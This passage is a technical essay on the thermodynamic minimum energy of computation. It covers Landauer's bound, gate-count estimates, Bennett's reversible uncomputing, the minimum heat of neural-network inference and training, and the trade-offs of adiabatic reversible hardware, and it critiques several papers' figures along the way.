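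*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) proposes measuring an algorithm's energy use by the bits it discards, alongside its time and memory. In this scheme, replacing a with a + b discards no bits, because subtracting b recovers a. In floating-point arithmetic, however, rounding can prevent this recovery. In the usual 32-bit format, FP32, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, and subtraction cannot determine whether the machine added 1 or 0.

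Counting by width also assumes that the machine discards each number after one use. A neural network multiplies the same weight (a number learned in training) by many different inputs. Counting the weight's bits for every multiplication makes sense if the chip fetches a new copy each time and then overwrites it. If the weight instead stays in place for a thousand multiplications, this method counts a thousand erasures when the chip overwrites the weight at most once.

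### Counting gates

DaemonicSigil's figure for an 8-bit multiplication was about what physics permits, so the gates of a particular design don't matter. Jacob Cannell called the figure "nonsense", partly because it ignored the design of workable multipliers. His objection is right for conventional chips, whose multipliers overwrite far more than 16 bits.

For conventional hardware, gates are easier to reason about than FLOP, because each gate has only one output bit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank suggests that gate operations might be a better unit than FLOP per second for measuring the computation needed to simulate a brain.

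Ho and colleagues describe a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. A full adder adds three bits instead of two and takes five simple gates, so the whole circuit has 16 + 8 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 64 gates. Extending the same layout to n-bit numbers takes n² AND gates, n(n − 2) full adders and n half adders, or

6n² − 8n gates in all.

This gives 8 gates for 2-bit numbers (as in the example above), 320 for 8-bit numbers and 5,888 for 32-bit numbers. At higher precisions, doubling the number of bits roughly quadruples the gate count. Going from 2-bit to 4-bit numbers increases it eightfold, while the information lost in an exact multiplication rises by only a fifth.

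In *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018), Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues use a gate count to set a limit for digital AI hardware. They assume that a 32-bit multiplication followed by an addition takes about 1,000 gates, and multiply by kT ln 2 to get 3×10⁻¹⁸ joules. The gate counts they list for five 32-bit multiplier designs range from 1,077 to 6,144, so the choice of design alone changes the limit by a factor of nearly six.

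At 8 bits their range is even wider, from 33 gates to 384. The 33 looks too low, since the 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues describe already has 64. It also conflicts with the paper's text, where going from 32 bits to 8 lowers the limit by a factor of 16, because the listed counts for that design fall by a factor of 33. The Braun multiplier has nearly the same layout as the circuit that Ho and colleagues describe, and its listed 344 gates are much closer to the 320 from the formula.

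These counts are for whole numbers. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a set of significant digits, and the hardware multiplies only the significant digits. FP32 has 24 significant binary digits, which take 3,264 gates to multiply in the layout above. A common FP8 format has only 4, which take 64 gates, a fifth of the 320 for 8-bit whole numbers. The hardware needs more gates to add the exponents and to shift and round the result. Adding two n-bit whole numbers takes only about 5n gates. Floating-point addition takes more because the hardware must first line up the digits.

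The next table gives the ceiling at 300 K for each way of counting, if every erasure releases exactly kT ln 2:

| What counts as erased | Numbers | Erasures per operation | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit per operation | any | 1 | 3.5×10²⁰ |
| Both inputs | 8-bit | 16 | 2.2×10¹⁹ |
| One number's width | 32-bit | 32 | 1.1×10¹⁹ |
| Every gate output | 4-bit whole numbers | 64 | 5.4×10¹⁸ |
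| Every gate output | 8-bit whole numbers | 320 | 1.1×10¹⁸ |
| Every gate output, as assumed by Hamerly's group | 32-bit | 1,000 | 3.5×10¹⁷ |
| Every gate output | significant digits of FP32 | 3,264 | 1.1×10¹⁷ |

From top to bottom, the ceiling falls by a factor of more than 3,000, partly because the precisions differ. For 8-bit numbers alone, counting every gate output instead of one bit per operation lowers the ceiling by a factor of 320.

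A multiplier also needs control logic, the circuits that decide which numbers go where and when. Ho and colleagues estimate its size from Nvidia's H100 AI processor, which has 80 billion transistors, runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles per second and performs 989 trillion FP16 operations per second. Dividing the transistors by the number of operations per clock cycle gives about 148,000 transistors per operation. They guess that at least a third of the chip serves FP16 arithmetic, and a third of 148,000 is still about ten times the 4,800 transistors they estimate for a 16-bit multiplier. This is partly why their estimate of transistor switches per 4-bit operation ranges so widely, from 30 to 3,000.

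### Counting every transistor

Demaine and colleagues give the highest count of erased bits. They consider a server with four Intel Xeon processors, which together perform 1.2×10¹² computations per second at 620 watts. These are general-purpose computations, estimated from a benchmark, not FLOP. Their pessimistic extreme assumes that each computation makes every one of a processor's 4.3 billion transistors discard a bit. Their optimistic extreme assumes that a 64-bit computation discards only the 64 bits of the register it overwrites. If efficiency keeps doubling every 1.57 years, as it had been, they expect computers to reach Landauer's bound in less than 18 years in the pessimistic case and within 59 years in the optimistic one. They think the truth probably lies in between.

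The pessimistic calculation is arithmetically inconsistent. Demaine and colleagues calculate that the server discards 3.2×10²⁵ bits per kilowatt-hour, and describe this as three orders of magnitude from Landauer's bound. They put the bound at 7.8×10⁻²⁸ kilowatt-hours per bit, which allows 1.3×10²⁷ bits per kilowatt-hour. The two figures differ by a factor of only 40, and recalculating the bound for 300 K barely changes this. At the stated rate of progress, a 40-fold gap would close in about 8 years instead of 18, and the optimistic case would take about 49 years instead of 59. Both published dates are consistent with gaps about 60 times wider than the published figures imply. The server has 4 × 15 = 60 processor cores, so the group may have used the whole machine's speed in one place and a single core's in another.

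A bigger problem is the pessimistic case's assumption that every transistor discards a bit in every computation. At 2.8 billion clock cycles per second, the server completes about 430 computations per cycle, or roughly 107 on each processor, so each transistor would have to discard more than 100 bits per cycle. A transistor in an ordinary logic circuit switches about once per cycle at most. If each transistor on the four processors instead discards one bit per cycle, the server discards 4.8×10¹⁹ bits per second and uses 1.3×10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit, about 4,500 times Landauer's bound. The published "three orders of magnitude" is therefore not far off for this version of the extreme, even though it doesn't follow from the paper's figures.

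The original assumption gives an impossible result for an AI processor. If every FP16 operation on an H100 erased 80 billion bits, the chip would have to release at least 227 kilowatts of heat, but it uses several hundred watts. Even one bit per transistor per cycle is too many, because a simple gate with one output bit contains four to six transistors, and Ho and colleagues estimate that about 10% of transistors switch in a typical cycle.

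### Whether the gate count is a minimum

Hamerly and colleagues write that any digital computer based on irreversible gates must use at least kT ln 2 per gate. Condon and colleagues have since shown that this isn't true in general. They analysed how Batcher's network, a well-known sorting circuit, sorts n random bits. Each gate puts two bits in order, which is irreversible because both 01 and 10 become 01. The number of gates grows as n log² n, but with the best possible gates, the total heat grows only as n, so the average heat per gate approaches zero as the network gets larger. Most gates receive bits that earlier gates have nearly sorted, so each one gets the same combination almost every time and erases little information.

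The heat a circuit releases depends on how its gates are arranged as well as how many it has. For example, a circuit that computes whether n random bits are all 1 can combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which is fast. It can also start with one bit and add the others one at a time. Condon and colleagues compare the heat that each arrangement releases beyond the minimum for the whole task. This excess grows in proportion to n for the pairwise circuit, but stays below a fixed amount for the chain. After a few steps in the chain, the running result is almost always 0, so a designer can build the later gates for that input. *Minimax entropy production for arbitrary processes* (2026) compares the pairwise circuit with a single device that computes the same answer in one step. For a large circuit, the worst-case excess heat is at least 58% higher with separate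 gates than with the single device.

A gate can also lose more than one bit. Demaine and colleagues define a gate's loss as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs, which gives log₂(4/2) = 1 bit for an AND gate. But an AND gate that discards two random input bits reduces their entropy from 2 bits to 0.81, a loss of 1.19 bits. The loss exceeds 1 bit because the two outputs are not equally likely. Landauer's three-bit machine lost the same amount in each cycle for the same reason.

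Condon and colleagues derive their savings for ideal hardware, in which gates run extremely slowly and a manufacturer can adapt each one to the data it will receive. They also prove that finding the exact best adaptation is intractable for large circuits, although a designer can get close by running the circuit on random inputs and recording what each gate receives. Chip makers use standard gates without these adaptations. For their products, one bit per gate is a reasonable estimate of the thermodynamic minimum, but a compute ceiling based on it wouldn't hold for all digital computers.

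A limit calculated by counting irreversible gates applies even less to machines that multiply without gates. Hamerly and colleagues propose one that encodes numbers in pulses of light and multiplies them by letting the pulses interfere. In their simulations, a network that recognises handwritten digits stayed close to its full accuracy with as little as 5×10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ joules of light per multiplication and addition, or 17 to 35 times kT ln 2. They describe this as below the Landauer limit, by which they mean the limit of 1,000 kT ln 2 for a 32-bit digital circuit with 1,000 irreversible gates. The device doesn't violate Landauer's bound, because the interference is reversible and erases nothing. The energy figure also covers only the light that enters the device, not the electronics that produce the pulses and read the results.

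## What a neural network has to erase when its steps can be undone

A compute ceiling has to hold for every way of doing a calculation, but counting gate outputs gives the erasures for only one. Treating the sum of each step's erasures as a minimum assumes that no other series of steps reaches the same answer with fewer erasures. This assumption is usually false, and for neural networks the sum can be thousands of times too high.

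Landauer came close to making this assumption himself. He thought most real computing would need many irreversible operations, which, as Condon and colleagues put it, implies a minimum heat proportional to the number of steps. He knew a machine could avoid erasing by saving everything it would otherwise discard. But these records would fill the memory, and the machine would have to erase them before reusing the space. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way to clear the records without erasing them.

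### Compute, copy, run backwards

An ordinary computer loses track of its past in two ways. It overwrites data, and it reaches the same point in a program from different places without noting which one it came from. Bennett's machine does the same work but has a second memory, the history, which starts out blank. It proceeds in three stages:

1. The machine runs the program. At each step, it records in the history which rule it has just applied. The present state and the latest entry together determine the previous state, so every step is logically reversible.
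2. It copies the answer into a third memory, which is also blank. Copying into blank memory erases nothing.
3. It runs the program backwards. It undoes the last step, clears the entry for that step, and continues until the history is blank and the working memory holds the original input again.

The machine now contains only the input and the answer. Clearing the history has no minimum energy requirement, because the program and the input determine every entry. Clearing intermediate results by running backwards is called uncomputing. The copy in stage 2 is essential because the backward run turns the original answer back into the input.

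The two-bit multiplier is a small example of this procedure. Counting each of its eight gate outputs as one erased bit gave eight erasures. Suppose instead that each gate leaves its inputs alone and writes its result by flipping a blank bit when the result is 1. Applying the same gate again flips the bit back. The machine runs the eight gates, copies the product into a blank register, and runs the gates again in reverse order. This returns all eight intermediate bits to 0 without erasing anything.

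### What the procedure costs in time and memory

If the original program takes n steps, uses s squares of memory and produces an answer of l symbols, Bennett's machine takes 4n + 4l + 5 steps, and its three memories occupy s, n + 1 and l + 2 squares. The 4n overstates the slowdown because Bennett splits each original step into two simpler ones. The machine does about twice the work of the original program.

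The history is a bigger problem, because it needs one square for every step. A program that runs for a billion steps (n) in a million squares of memory (s) would need a billion more squares for its history. Bennett's remedy is to split the program into segments. After each segment, the machine saves a checkpoint (a copy of its working memory), runs the segment backwards to clear the history, and reuses that space for the next segment. At the end, it clears the checkpoints by reversing the whole series. The temporary memory falls to about 2√(ns) squares, or 63 million in this example, but the machine performs every original step twice forwards and twice backwards.

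In 1989 Bennett extended the idea by nesting segments inside larger segments. To get from checkpoint 0 to checkpoint 2, the machine computes checkpoint 1, computes checkpoint 2 from it, and then uncomputes checkpoint 1. This takes three segment runs instead of two, but leaves only one new checkpoint in memory. Applying the same trick to each half, then to each quarter, and so on ten times, covers 2¹⁰ = 1,024 segments in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs. Larger groups give other compromises for the same job:

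| How the machine groups 1,024 segments | Most checkpoints held at once | Segment runs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 2.0 |
| Groups of 32, nested two deep | 63 | 3,969 | 3.9 |
| Groups of 4, nested five deep | 16 | 16,807 | 16 |
| Groups of 2, nested ten deep | 11 | 59,049 | 58 |

Clearing the history within each segment doubles these slowdowns. With suitable groups, the extra memory grows only with the logarithm of the running time, and the running time grows slightly faster than the original program's. Condon and colleagues note that nobody knows whether a reversible machine can always match an ordinary one in both time and memory to within a constant factor. The best known methods increase at least one of the two by more than a constant factor.

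These overheads make reversible computing slower or larger, but they don't set a minimum heat per operation. A machine that runs short of memory can erase a few checkpoints outright. The minimum heat is then kT ln 2 per bit erased, and the rest of the work has no minimum.

### The minimum for a whole computation

After the third stage, the machine still holds its input. If it has to clear the input before the next task, the minimum heat is

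Q ≥ kT ln 2 × [H(input) − H(output)],

where H is entropy in bits.

*The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) explains where this formula comes from. The machine starts with all its registers in a known state. Loading the input requires no minimum energy dissipation, because the registers hold nothing that needs erasing. The machine then computes the output and clears everything else, so its entropy falls from H(input) to H(output). Finally, it passes the output to the user, which also requires no minimum dissipation.

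The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula. Let H₀ be the entropy of the machine's whole memory at the start, H₁ the entropy after one step, and so on up to Hₙ. The falls in entropy add up to

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ) = H₀ − Hₙ.

The losses of each step can be added up if each is measured as a fall in the entropy of the whole memory, because the intermediate entropies then cancel. It is a mistake to add up overwritten gate outputs or registers whose old values the machine could still compute from what remains. *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2019) makes the same point about hardware. The heat due to the fall in entropy depends only on which output belongs to each input and how likely each input is. Two other terms, which depend on the physical device, can add to this heat.

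Wolpert and Kolchinsky showed that a circuit of separate gates generally releases more heat than this minimum. D'Ambrosia and colleagues also leave out the heat from resetting intermediate registers, so they call their results lower bounds. The formula is therefore a poor forecast of the heat a conventional chip releases, but a lower bound on heat is the right kind of quantity for deriving a compute ceiling.

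When the output determines the input, the two entropies are equal and the minimum is zero. Bennett also gives a procedure for this case. It needs a second program that computes the input from the output. The machine first produces the output while keeping the input. It then runs the second program on the output to get another copy of the input, and uses one copy to clear the other. Finally, it runs the second program backwards to remove the remaining copy. The method is practical only if the second program is reasonably fast.

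Condon and colleagues add that even a real erasure doesn't have to waste energy in the strict thermodynamic sense. Their example is a particle in a cylinder, where the top half stands for 1 and the bottom half for 0. A piston that slowly pushes the particle into the bottom half erases the bit and releases heat. If the piston then moves slowly back, the particle pushes against it and returns all the work. But this makes the bit random again, so a machine that needs the blank memory for its next task can't recover the energy this way.

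### A classifier for handwritten digits

A small neural network shows how much the choice between these counts matters. Whitelam (2025), in *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*, uses one that reads a handwritten digit from an image of 784 pixels and gets 97.3% of test images right. It has two layers of 32 artificial neurons and an output layer of 10, one for each digit. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called an activation function. This takes one multiplication and one addition (a multiply-add) per weight, so the network performs

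784 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 10 = 26,432 multiply-adds

for each image. Whitelam puts the energy of one multiply-add on digital hardware at about a picojoule (10⁻¹² joules), which he describes as an order-of-magnitude estimate. If each pixel is an 8-bit number, the image contains 784 × 8 = 6,272 bits. At 300 K, the possible minimums are:

| What the machine erases for each image | Bits | Minimum heat (J) | Digital hardware's energy as a multiple of this |
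|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits per multiply-add | 26,432,000 | 7.6×10⁻¹⁴ | 350,000 |
| 10 bits per FLOP | 528,640 | 1.5×10⁻¹⁵ | 17 million |
| The image | 6,272 | 1.8×10⁻¹⁷ | 1.5 billion |
| The answer alone, stored in 4 bits | 4 | 1.1×10⁻²⁰ | 2.3 trillion |

The digital hardware uses 2.6×10⁻⁸ joules in every row. An author who assumes 1,000 erasures per multiply-add (Hamerly's gate count for 32-bit numbers) would conclude that engineers can cut this energy by five and a half orders of magnitude. The minimum energy is 4,200 times lower for a machine that uncomputes its intermediate results and then clears the image. Even one erased bit per multiply-add would mean erasing four times as many bits as the image contains.

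The 6,272 bits are an upper estimate, because much of a picture of a digit is blank background and so its entropy is lower than its number of bits. The machine may not need to erase the image. If it holds the original in long-term storage and has loaded a working copy, it can clear the copy by comparing it with the original, since, as Bennett notes, removing a duplicate throws away no information. The machine then has to erase only the answer, once nobody needs it, and Landauer's bound sets no minimum energy for using the image.

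The weights add nothing to these figures, because they stay in memory for the next image. A reversible version of this network would need about 26 million bits of history if it recorded every gate output, but most of the work is addition, which the machine can undo without any history. It computes one product, adds it to a neuron's running sum, and uncomputes the product. As long as it still has the weight and the neuron's input, it can later recompute the product and subtract it. With 32-bit sums for the 74 neurons and 8-bit activations for the 64 in the two inner layers, the machine has to store only 2,880 bits, plus scratch space for one multiplication at a time. It does about four times the original work, because it computes and uncomputes every product once on the way forward and once on the way back. This works exactly for whole numbers, but with floating-point sums the machine would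 also have to store the digits that rounding removes.

Clearing the image after 52,864 FLOP corresponds to 2.9×10²¹ FLOP per joule, about 100 times Davidson and colleagues' ceiling for irreversible operations. A machine could approach that figure only if its hardware also recovered the signal energy. A gate count can also fail because a device has no digital gates. Whitelam estimates from simulations that one such device, an analogue one driven by thermal noise, could classify a digit with 92% accuracy using about 10⁵ kT, or 4×10⁻¹⁶ joules. That is about 1/180 of the supposed minimum in the table's top row.

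The counts differ even more for larger networks. A language model that uses all of its 100 billion weights for each token performs about 200 billion FLOP per token. At 10 erasures per FLOP, its minimum heat per token is eleven orders of magnitude above the figure in *Photons = Tokens*. This higher minimum applies to a machine that discards its intermediate results, while the figure in the paper applies to one that uncomputes all of them and erases only the text.

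### Whether activation functions must release heat

Tkachenko took a position between these extremes in the first version of his 2025 paper. He divided each layer of a network into a linear part, which multiplies by the weights and adds, and an activation function. For the activation function he chose ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. He argued that light or another signal passing through a suitable medium could perform the linear part without any minimum heat, whereas the activation functions impose an "unavoidable energy cost". His formula is

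E_min = 2 kT ln 2 × f × N.

Here N is the number of neurons, and f is the average fraction that change from active (a positive sum) to inactive between one input and the next. The factor of 2 is needed because about as many neurons change from inactive to active.

Suppose the digit classifier used ReLU in its 64 inner neurons and each neuron was active for a random half of the images. Then f would be 1/4, and the minimum would be 32 kT ln 2, or 9×10⁻²⁰ joules per image. This is about 200 times less than the minimum for clearing the image.

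Tkachenko's formula counts neurons that switch, but Landauer's bound applies to lost information. If a neuron is active for a random 10% of inputs, overwriting its active-or-inactive bit without using any other record of the old value loses 0.47 bits on average, while the formula gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the machine has such a record and uses it, the bound sets no minimum heat for switching the neuron.

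A ReLU also merges far more than two states. If its input is a signed 8-bit number, 128 negative values and 0 all become 0. About half of random inputs produce an output of 0, and each time this loses the 7 bits needed to identify which of the 129 values went in. If the machine discards the original number, the average loss is therefore 3.5 bits per neuron, compared with the 0.5 bits per neuron calculated from the formula for the classifier.

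If the machine keeps the ReLU's input, or can recompute it from the layer's input, it loses no information. It writes the ReLU's result into blank memory, uses it in the next layer, and uncomputes it at the end. Tkachenko's word "unavoidable" therefore applies only to a machine that discards the activation function's input and can't reconstruct it.

The linear part needs the same condition. The classifier's first layer turns 784 numbers into 32 sums, and in general nobody can recover the 784 numbers from those sums. A device that kept only the sums would lose most of the image before applying any activation function. A lossless optical device avoids this because the rest of the light leaves by other paths. A designer who may keep that light may also keep the inputs to the activation functions, so the supposed difference between the linear part and the activation functions disappears.

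Tkachenko has since rewritten the paper and dropped the claim. The new version, *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025), describes a network made of springs. Each neuron is a movable coordinate, and a spring pulls it towards the value that the previous layer and the activation function prescribe. The energy is

(κ/2) × the sum of the squared mismatches,

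where κ is the stiffness of the springs. For every input there is exactly one arrangement with no mismatch anywhere, and this arrangement contains the network's answer. If the operator changes the input very slowly, the neurons follow it and stay in thermal equilibrium. The work needed is then the change in free energy, and Tkachenko proves that the free energy is the same for every input, every set of weights and every activation function. The minimum for running the network is therefore zero, with or without ReLU.

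He now describes Landauer's bound as "the price of multistable memory, not of computation". A digital bit has two long-lived states, so it can stay in an old state after its surroundings change, and resetting it loses information. The spring network has only one stable arrangement for each input, so it has no old state to erase. This calculation excludes the memory that supplies the images and records the answers, and erasing that memory still dissipates at least kT ln 2 per random bit.

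At finite speed, the springs lag behind and friction produces heat. Tkachenko estimates that a network running at the fastest rate that still gives reliable answers produces at least about kT of heat per dimension of its widest layer. If this carried over to the digit classifier, whose layers after the input have at most 32 neurons, the minimum would be about 32 kT, or 1.3×10⁻¹⁹ joules. The estimate depends on the network's width, not on its 26,432 multiply-adds.

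### One weight, and what training discards

D'Ambrosia and colleagues also find a minimum heat close to zero for a digital machine, though for a much simpler model. They fit a line through the origin, y = wx, to noisy data. To use the model, the machine multiplies a new x by w, replaces x with the result, and keeps w. They calculate that a floating-point number drawn from a bell curve around zero has an entropy of about p + 2.46 bits, almost regardless of the curve's width, where p is the number of significant binary digits. In FP32, x and wx therefore both have an entropy of about 26.5 bits, so the minimum heat from replacing x with wx is approximately zero.

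Multiplying x by w loses far less information than the 32 bits or more lost in multiplying two random 32-bit numbers. Because w is fixed and stays in memory, the machine can usually recover x by dividing the product by w.

Rounding prevents this recovery from being exact, as D'Ambrosia and colleagues acknowledge. With three significant digits, 1.5 × 7.00 and 1.5 × 7.01 both give 10.5. When a machine multiplies by a fixed weight and rounds to the nearest number in the same binary format, at most two neighbouring inputs can give the same result, unless the result is too large or too small for the format. Each such multiplication therefore loses at most one bit. D'Ambrosia and colleagues also expect a nonzero minimum for models with several weights whose output doesn't determine their inputs, and the digit classifier is such a model.

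Fitting the line costs more, because the machine takes in many data points and keeps a single number. For n independent data points, the minimum is

kT ln 2 × [n × H(x, y) − H(w)],

where H(x, y) is the joint entropy of one data point. If the noise and the signal are equally strong, H(x, y) is about 52 bits in FP32, so the minimum is about 1.5×10⁻¹⁹ joules per data point. It grows almost linearly with the amount of data. Precision accounts for about 90% of the total, since each data point contains two numbers with 24 significant binary digits each. Cleaner data lower the minimum slightly, because y then becomes easier to predict from x.

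D'Ambrosia and colleagues find nearly the same bound when the machine uses stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method that adjusts the weight slightly after each small batch of data. The bound again depends mostly on the number of data points. Their calculation assumes a fresh batch at every step. If the machine instead went through the same stored data ten times, the bound for the whole run would still include the data only once.

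These figures also assume, as an accounting convention, that the machine discards its data after training. D'Ambrosia and colleagues state this and cite reversible algorithms for both methods. A developer who keeps the data set can, in principle, avoid this energy use. Even if the developer discards it, the minimum is only 1.5×10⁻⁷ joules for a trillion data points.

Tkachenko finds that training his spring network takes an "irreducible" amount of energy, a few kT per parameter, however slowly the training proceeds. This minimum applies to the physical process in his model but not to every way of training a network, because Bennett's procedure works for any deterministic program with enough memory, including one that trains a network.

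### The claim that every inference step costs kT ln 2

Xu and Li (2025), in *Information Physics of Intelligence*, assign a minimum heat of kT ln 2 to every step of inference, which they define as deriving one statement from others in a formal logic. They multiply the number of steps in the shortest derivation by ln 2 and call the result "derivation entropy". They use it to estimate when an AI system should store an answer rather than derive it again.

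The energy assigned to each step is an assumption and does not follow from Landauer's bound. Xu and Li assume that inference steps are logically irreversible and that each erases "O(1) bits". This notation means at most some fixed number of bits, which could be zero, so it can't establish a minimum. They also say earlier that each irreversible step erases at least one bit, which is wrong in general. For example, multiplying two random 8-bit numbers and keeping the product and one input is irreversible, but loses only 0.03 bits on average.

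Derivations in logic are easy to undo because they leave their premises intact. A reasoner who derives "Socrates is mortal" from "all humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human" still has both premises and can derive the conclusion again. A machine can therefore derive as many lines as its memory allows, copy the conclusion, and uncompute the rest. It has to erase something only if it discards a premise that it can't reconstruct.

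Xu and Li also argue that representing I bits without loss must dissipate at least I × kT ln 2. But they define a lossless representation as one that anyone can decode unambiguously, so the original information survives and Landauer's bound gives no minimum for the process. Their proof reaches a positive figure by equating writing a bit to memory with erasing one. Its units are also inconsistent, because the constant in their general bound is an energy multiplied by a time, but they later set it equal to kT ln 2, which is an energy.

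A machine that overwrites one random bit at every step, and keeps no record from which it could recover that bit, must release at least kT ln 2 of heat per step. Xu and Li's figure for the energy per step is correct for such a machine. If a machine uncomputes its steps, the minimum energy needed to derive an answer again falls towards zero. The choice between storing an answer and deriving it again then depends on memory and running time, which Landauer's bound does not limit.

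## What reversible hardware saves and what it costs

No processor now on sale would use less energy if its programs uncomputed their intermediate results. An ordinary CMOS circuit loses its signal energy at every switch, whether or not it loses information, so running a program forwards and then backwards would roughly double the electricity used. Uncomputing saves energy only on circuits that recover most of their signal energy.

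Writers on compute ceilings make two opposite mistakes about reversible computers. Some ignore them and present a figure such as 3×10¹⁹ FLOP per joule as a limit for all computers, when it applies only to those that erase information. Others treat reversible computing as a way around the limit with no drawbacks. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, an article about a test chip, suggests the technology could bring a scaling law that "decouples performance growth from energy consumption". But reversible circuits use less energy per operation by running more slowly, so a machine needs more of them to do the same work in the same time.

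### Charging a wire slowly

A wire and the transistors attached to it store charge like a capacitor, with capacitance C. To turn a 0 into a 1, a conventional circuit connects the wire to a supply at the full voltage V, through a transistor with resistance R. The supply delivers CV² of energy. Half stays on the wire, and the other half, CV²/2, heats the transistor. The stored half becomes heat when the circuit later connects the wire to ground. Neither loss depends on the resistance or on the speed of the switch.

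In adiabatic charging, the supply voltage instead rises steadily from zero to V over a time t. The wire's voltage follows just behind, so only a small voltage drives the current through the transistor. The heat is Q²R/t, as in Frank's method for clearing a bit. Since the charge Q is CV, this equals

(RC/t) × CV².

The formula holds when t is much longer than RC, which is roughly the time the circuit takes to respond. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) gives the loss as a fraction 2RC/t of the conventional one. If RC is 1 picosecond and the ramp lasts 100 picoseconds, the loss falls 50-fold. When the supply ramps down, the charge flows back into it with an equally small loss.

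A conventional gate with the same RC settles within a few picoseconds, so the ramp makes each step tens of times slower. The gates that Łukowski and colleagues describe also go through four phases per cycle: they compute, hold the result for the next gate, return the charge and wait. With 100-picosecond ramps, a cycle takes 400 picoseconds, and a signal takes 2 nanoseconds to pass through 20 gates.

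Slow ramps save energy only if the circuit never turns on a transistor with a voltage across it and never turns one off while current is flowing. Each violation loses a fixed amount of energy, proportional to CV², however long the ramp. Logical reversibility matters because a circuit can return a wire's charge smoothly only if something in the machine still determines whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1.

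*RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026), a paper on software that converts ordinary circuit designs into adiabatic ones, therefore puts the energy lost in erasing a bit inside an adiabatic gate at about CV², not kT ln 2. For a gate made with a 45-nanometre process, CV² is 2.06×10⁻¹⁵ joules, or about 720,000 times Landauer's bound. In the 50-fold example, the ramp loses 1% of CV². If one switch in a hundred also erased a bit, the loss would double and the saving would fall to 25-fold.

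Reversible logic can be worth using long before any chip comes near Landauer's bound. A forecast for adiabatic chips should count CV² of energy per erasure, but a ceiling for all computers should not, because other devices can erase a bit with much less energy.

### From a limit on energy to a limit on hardware

Thornton describes the trade-off between energy and time as roughly one for one. Cutting the heat per operation tenfold makes each circuit ten times slower, so maintaining the same throughput requires ten times as many circuits. AI work suits this arrangement because many processors can share it in parallel (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

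Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire Computing, a London company developing reversible chips, told FirstPrinciples that halving a chip's clock speed reduces its energy by a factor of four. Two such chips then match the original speed at half the power. The factor of four applies to power, the energy used per second. Energy per operation only halves, because the slower chip also does half as many operations per second.

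The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let N circuits each switch once per ramp, with a total power of P for the whole machine. They make N/t switches per second, each of which loses (RC/t) × CV². Eliminating t gives

switches per second = √(N × P / (RC × CV²)).

In a conventional machine that already uses all its available power, extra circuits add no throughput, because every switch loses the same fixed amount of energy. In an ideal adiabatic machine, four times as many circuits double the throughput on the same power. At a fixed power, the formula limits operations per joule for any given amount of hardware, but that limit rises without bound as hardware is added. A compute ceiling for such machines would therefore have to include how much hardware someone can build and pay for.

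That cost can easily exceed the saving. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 and uses $2,000 of electricity over its life. Two chips at half speed would cost $20,000 and use $1,000 of electricity, so the same work would cost $21,000 instead of $12,000. Doubling the hardware saves money only if the electricity costs more than twice as much as the chip. In a 2023 forum thread, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell wrote that graphics processor production was by far the bottleneck for AI at the time. In those conditions, a technology that saves electricity by using more chips uses more of the scarcer resource.

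Slower chips may offset some of the expense. Quanta Magazine says they might need less cooling, so builders could pack them closer together and save space, materials and time moving data. But Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, said in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* that dense packing also raises the cost.

### What still becomes heat

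The square-root formula assumes that slowing down always saves energy. In real circuits it stops doing so, because transistors leak a little current even when they are off. Thornton gives the heat per cycle as approximately

(RC/t) × CV² + fixed losses + leakage power × t.

The next table applies this to the 45-nanometre gate, assuming an RC of 1 picosecond, a leakage of one nanowatt and no fixed losses:

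| Ramp length | Ramp loss (J) | Leakage (J) | Total (J) | Saving over CV²/2 | Hardware for equal throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ps | 2.1×10⁻¹⁷ | 1.0×10⁻¹⁹ | 2.1×10⁻¹⁷ | 50-fold | 1 |
| 1.4 ns | 1.5×10⁻¹⁸ | 1.4×10⁻¹⁸ | 2.9×10⁻¹⁸ | 360-fold | 14 |
| 10 ns | 2.1×10⁻¹⁹ | 1.0×10⁻¹⁷ | 1.0×10⁻¹⁷ | 100-fold | 100 |
| 100 ns | 2.1×10⁻²⁰ | 1.0×10⁻¹⁶ | 1.0×10⁻¹⁶ | 10-fold | 1,000 |
| 720 ns | 2.9×10⁻²¹ | 7.2×10⁻¹⁶ | 7.2×10⁻¹⁶ | 1.4-fold | 7,200 |

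The total loss is lowest with a ramp of 1.4 nanoseconds, when the gate loses about 1,000 times Landauer's bound. In the last row, the ramp loss alone has fallen to the bound, but leakage cancels nearly all of the saving. Transistors with a hundredth of the leakage would lower the minimum total loss only tenfold, and reaching that minimum would take ramps ten times as long.

The fixed losses can matter more than leakage. Łukowski and colleagues simulated a family of adiabatic gates in a 16-nanometre process and found three such losses. The transistor that returns a wire's charge to the supply stops conducting at low voltage, stranding the remaining charge. At the start of each cycle, the gate also partly charges an output wire that should stay at zero, then dumps that charge to ground. In gates with several transistors in series, some charge gets trapped between them. Thornton's software models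 this family as having no fixed loss, so its estimates for these gates are probably too favourable.

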